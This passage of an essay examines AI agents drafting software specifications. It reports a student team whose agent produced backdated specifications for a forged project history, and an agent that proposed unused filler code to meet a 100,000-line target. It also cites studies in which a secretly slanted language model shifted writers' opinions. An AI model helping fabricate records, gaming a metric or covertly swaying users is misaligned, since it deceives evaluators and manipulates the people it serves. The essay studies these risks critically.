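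One team forged its project history. The original contained 39 changes and no specifications. On the day the work was due, a student asked the agent for specifications dated from the project's first day, adding that "it cannot be from today". The team then replaced the history with one of 75 changes, 22 of which added specifications. Three were dated before the repository existed. Thirteen of the 22 had timestamps ending in exactly zero seconds, though fewer than one would be expected by chance (22 / 60 = 0.37). GitHub's activity log showed the replacement.

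The faking that Parnas and Clements recommended at least recorded real decisions, whereas this team made its decisions without any document and invented one afterward. An agent makes an invented record easy to produce and hard to detect from its text, so an organization that relies on specifications as evidence needs a log that the drafters can't edit.

The assignment made careful work unlikely. Students had one week to produce an application with at least 100,000 lines of code, for 30% of their grade. The median student spent eight hours on it, or 16 hours per pair, so reaching the target would have meant producing 6,250 lines an hour, faster than anyone can read. The rules required specifications to come first but did not require students to write them, and 39% of the students had never written one before asking an agent for code. They also had no customer to satisfy and no need to maintain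 the result. A company with months to work and users to answer to might behave differently.

The 100,000-line target is an example of a bad acceptance criterion. The instructors wanted ambitious applications that no pair could write by hand, but the target measured only lines of code. Only three teams reached it, all with generated code that their applications never used. In one case this filler made up 99.5% of the total, and an agent had proposed generating it after the student asked how to reach 100,000 lines. Another of the three, the team that backdated its specifications, added such files even though its agent had warned that they would be "artificial inflation". The instructors now suggest replacing the line count with a count of features that demonstrably work.

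### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Only 39% of the lines of code that the students added could be traced to a specification, and 58% of the students disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, offers terms for this situation. Programmers have long used "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder, and Storey adds "cognitive debt" and "intent debt".

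| | Where it builds up | What becomes difficult | An example at the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical debt | In the code | Changing the system | The booking limit appears in six places in the program |
| Cognitive debt | Among the people | Reasoning about a change | Nobody can predict what a higher limit would do to the waiting room |
| Intent debt | In missing or outdated documents | Knowing what the system is for | No page explains why the limit is 48 |

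Storey developed the idea after meeting a student team that could no longer make simple changes by the eighth week of a course. The students blamed messy code, but none could explain why they had made certain decisions, and they hadn't written the reasons down. The article suggests warning signs, such as changes with unexpected results and newcomers who are slow to become useful. It doesn't measure any of the three debts or show that agents increase them, so the model is still a proposal about where to look for problems.

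An agent's draft specification can be misleading. If nobody has read it, it would appear to reduce intent debt because the document now exists, while the team's understanding continues to decline. Storey warns against this kind of automation because it produces "the appearance of understanding". The article also reports the opposing view that teams rarely need to know how they got to where they are and can reconstruct what they need.

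The word "debt" suggests that the organization once had an intention and failed to preserve it, as when a manager had a good reason for choosing 48 bookings but never wrote it down. The word fits less well when an agent picked 48 and nobody considered the question, because no reason existed and any explanation written later would be invented. Agarwal and colleagues observe that most of the archived specifications in the GitHub repositories are agents' descriptions of what changed, without the reasons for it, so they carry some of this risk.

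### Drafts that change the writer's mind

Even people who engage with an AI's text may come away wanting something different. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

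In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who wrote with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinions the other way. Both shifts were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22 and 0.19). Most participants didn't notice the slant. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

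The convenience of accepting suggestions doesn't fully explain what people wrote. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned toward the assistant's side. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without firm attitudes may infer their opinion from what they have just written. If that is right, the effect should be strongest on questions a principal has never considered, such as how many overfull days are acceptable. Participants answered the survey in the same session they wrote in, so the experiment can't show how long the new opinions lasted.

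*Reactive Writers*, a follow-up by Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), looked at how this happens. The researchers replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking, then analyzed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote with an opinionated assistant. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had finished forming their own ideas. The writers switched from thinking of things to say to deciding whether they agreed with what was on the screen, and then built on it. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

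It is easy to get someone to agree with a drafted requirement. A clinic manager who reads "the schedule shall minimize idle time" will agree with it, and may add detail about idle time. The sentence isn't false, but it has replaced whatever the manager might have written first. Bond and colleagues saw something similar when students who had read four sample objectives then missed more of their own.

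Both experiments used an old, deliberately slanted model that suggested a sentence or two at a time. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) comes closer to the case of an agent that hands over a complete draft. For each of three political proposals, the same 1,501 British adults rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A current model then wrote a paragraph from one of these inputs, which participants could edit to reflect their opinion. They changed the text only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways.

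The editing rate was below 30% whichever input the model had received. This might mean that the drafts were accurate, since the participants had already written out their views and were well placed to spot a mistake. But when the model had only a rating, such as 80, it had to supply the reasons for supporting the proposal itself, and the participants mostly left them unchanged. The editing figures don't show whether anyone's opinion shifted, but they do suggest that people approve a text when its conclusion matches theirs, without checking that the reasoning does. If the clinic's manager wants a fuller schedule and the draft recommends one, the manager may approve it along with a ranking of priorities that nobody at the clinic chose.

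### The case for letting the agent draft

This doesn't mean principals should go back to writing every specification themselves. Most wouldn't, so the realistic alternative to an agent's draft is often a single sentence from the principal.

Lihua Ou spent nearly five months writing eleven versions of a manual, which an agent could produce in a morning. Her customer, Berry, would still have had to read them, and several users told Agarwal and colleagues that their own attention was the bottleneck. In Pinto and colleagues' study, specifications committed by agents had a median length of 677 words, compared with 197 for those of undeclared origin. A principal may be better off asking for a one-page draft than for a complete one.

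Agents' drafts also look more complete. Among the students' specifications, 91% of those committed by agents contained acceptance criteria, compared with 73% of the undeclared ones. Two teams' undeclared specifications account for nearly all of that gap. One team committed 13 placeholders with the sentence "Details will be added here", and the other organized its documents by technical layer and listed no criteria. The more modest conclusion is that an agent reliably fills in every section, whereas people under pressure sometimes leave one blank. An agent's confident guess can hide the fact that nobody has made a decision, which a blank section would at least show.

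The best reason to have an agent write a draft is to give the principal something to disagree with. People who can't list their aims from memory can often recognize that a proposed rule is wrong, as the five interviewees did when an agent's draft exposed a gap in their thinking. Even a bad draft can work quite well for this purpose. If the clinic's agent proposes 50 bookings a day, for example, the nurses will have many objections.

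The draft has to reach people who might object, and they have to do more than approve it. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to act before accepting its output, and recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even when agents write everything else. Pinto and colleagues suggest having students commit a first draft before an agent edits it, or record what they changed in the agent's draft and why. Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), who report on two gatherings of researchers and engineers in *Skills for the future software profession*, expect the defining human skill to be judging whether a specification captures what people intend. That is hard to judge for someone who hasn't yet worked out what they intend.

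The interviewees described no tool that presents alternative designs or records rejected ones, though an agent could easily do both. At the clinic, the agent could draft everything on the page except two numbers, the longest acceptable wait and the number of overfull days allowed in a year. Finance and nursing would each fill these in before seeing the other's answers or the agent's suggestions. If one wrote 57 days and the other 10, they would know what to discuss before anyone built the system.
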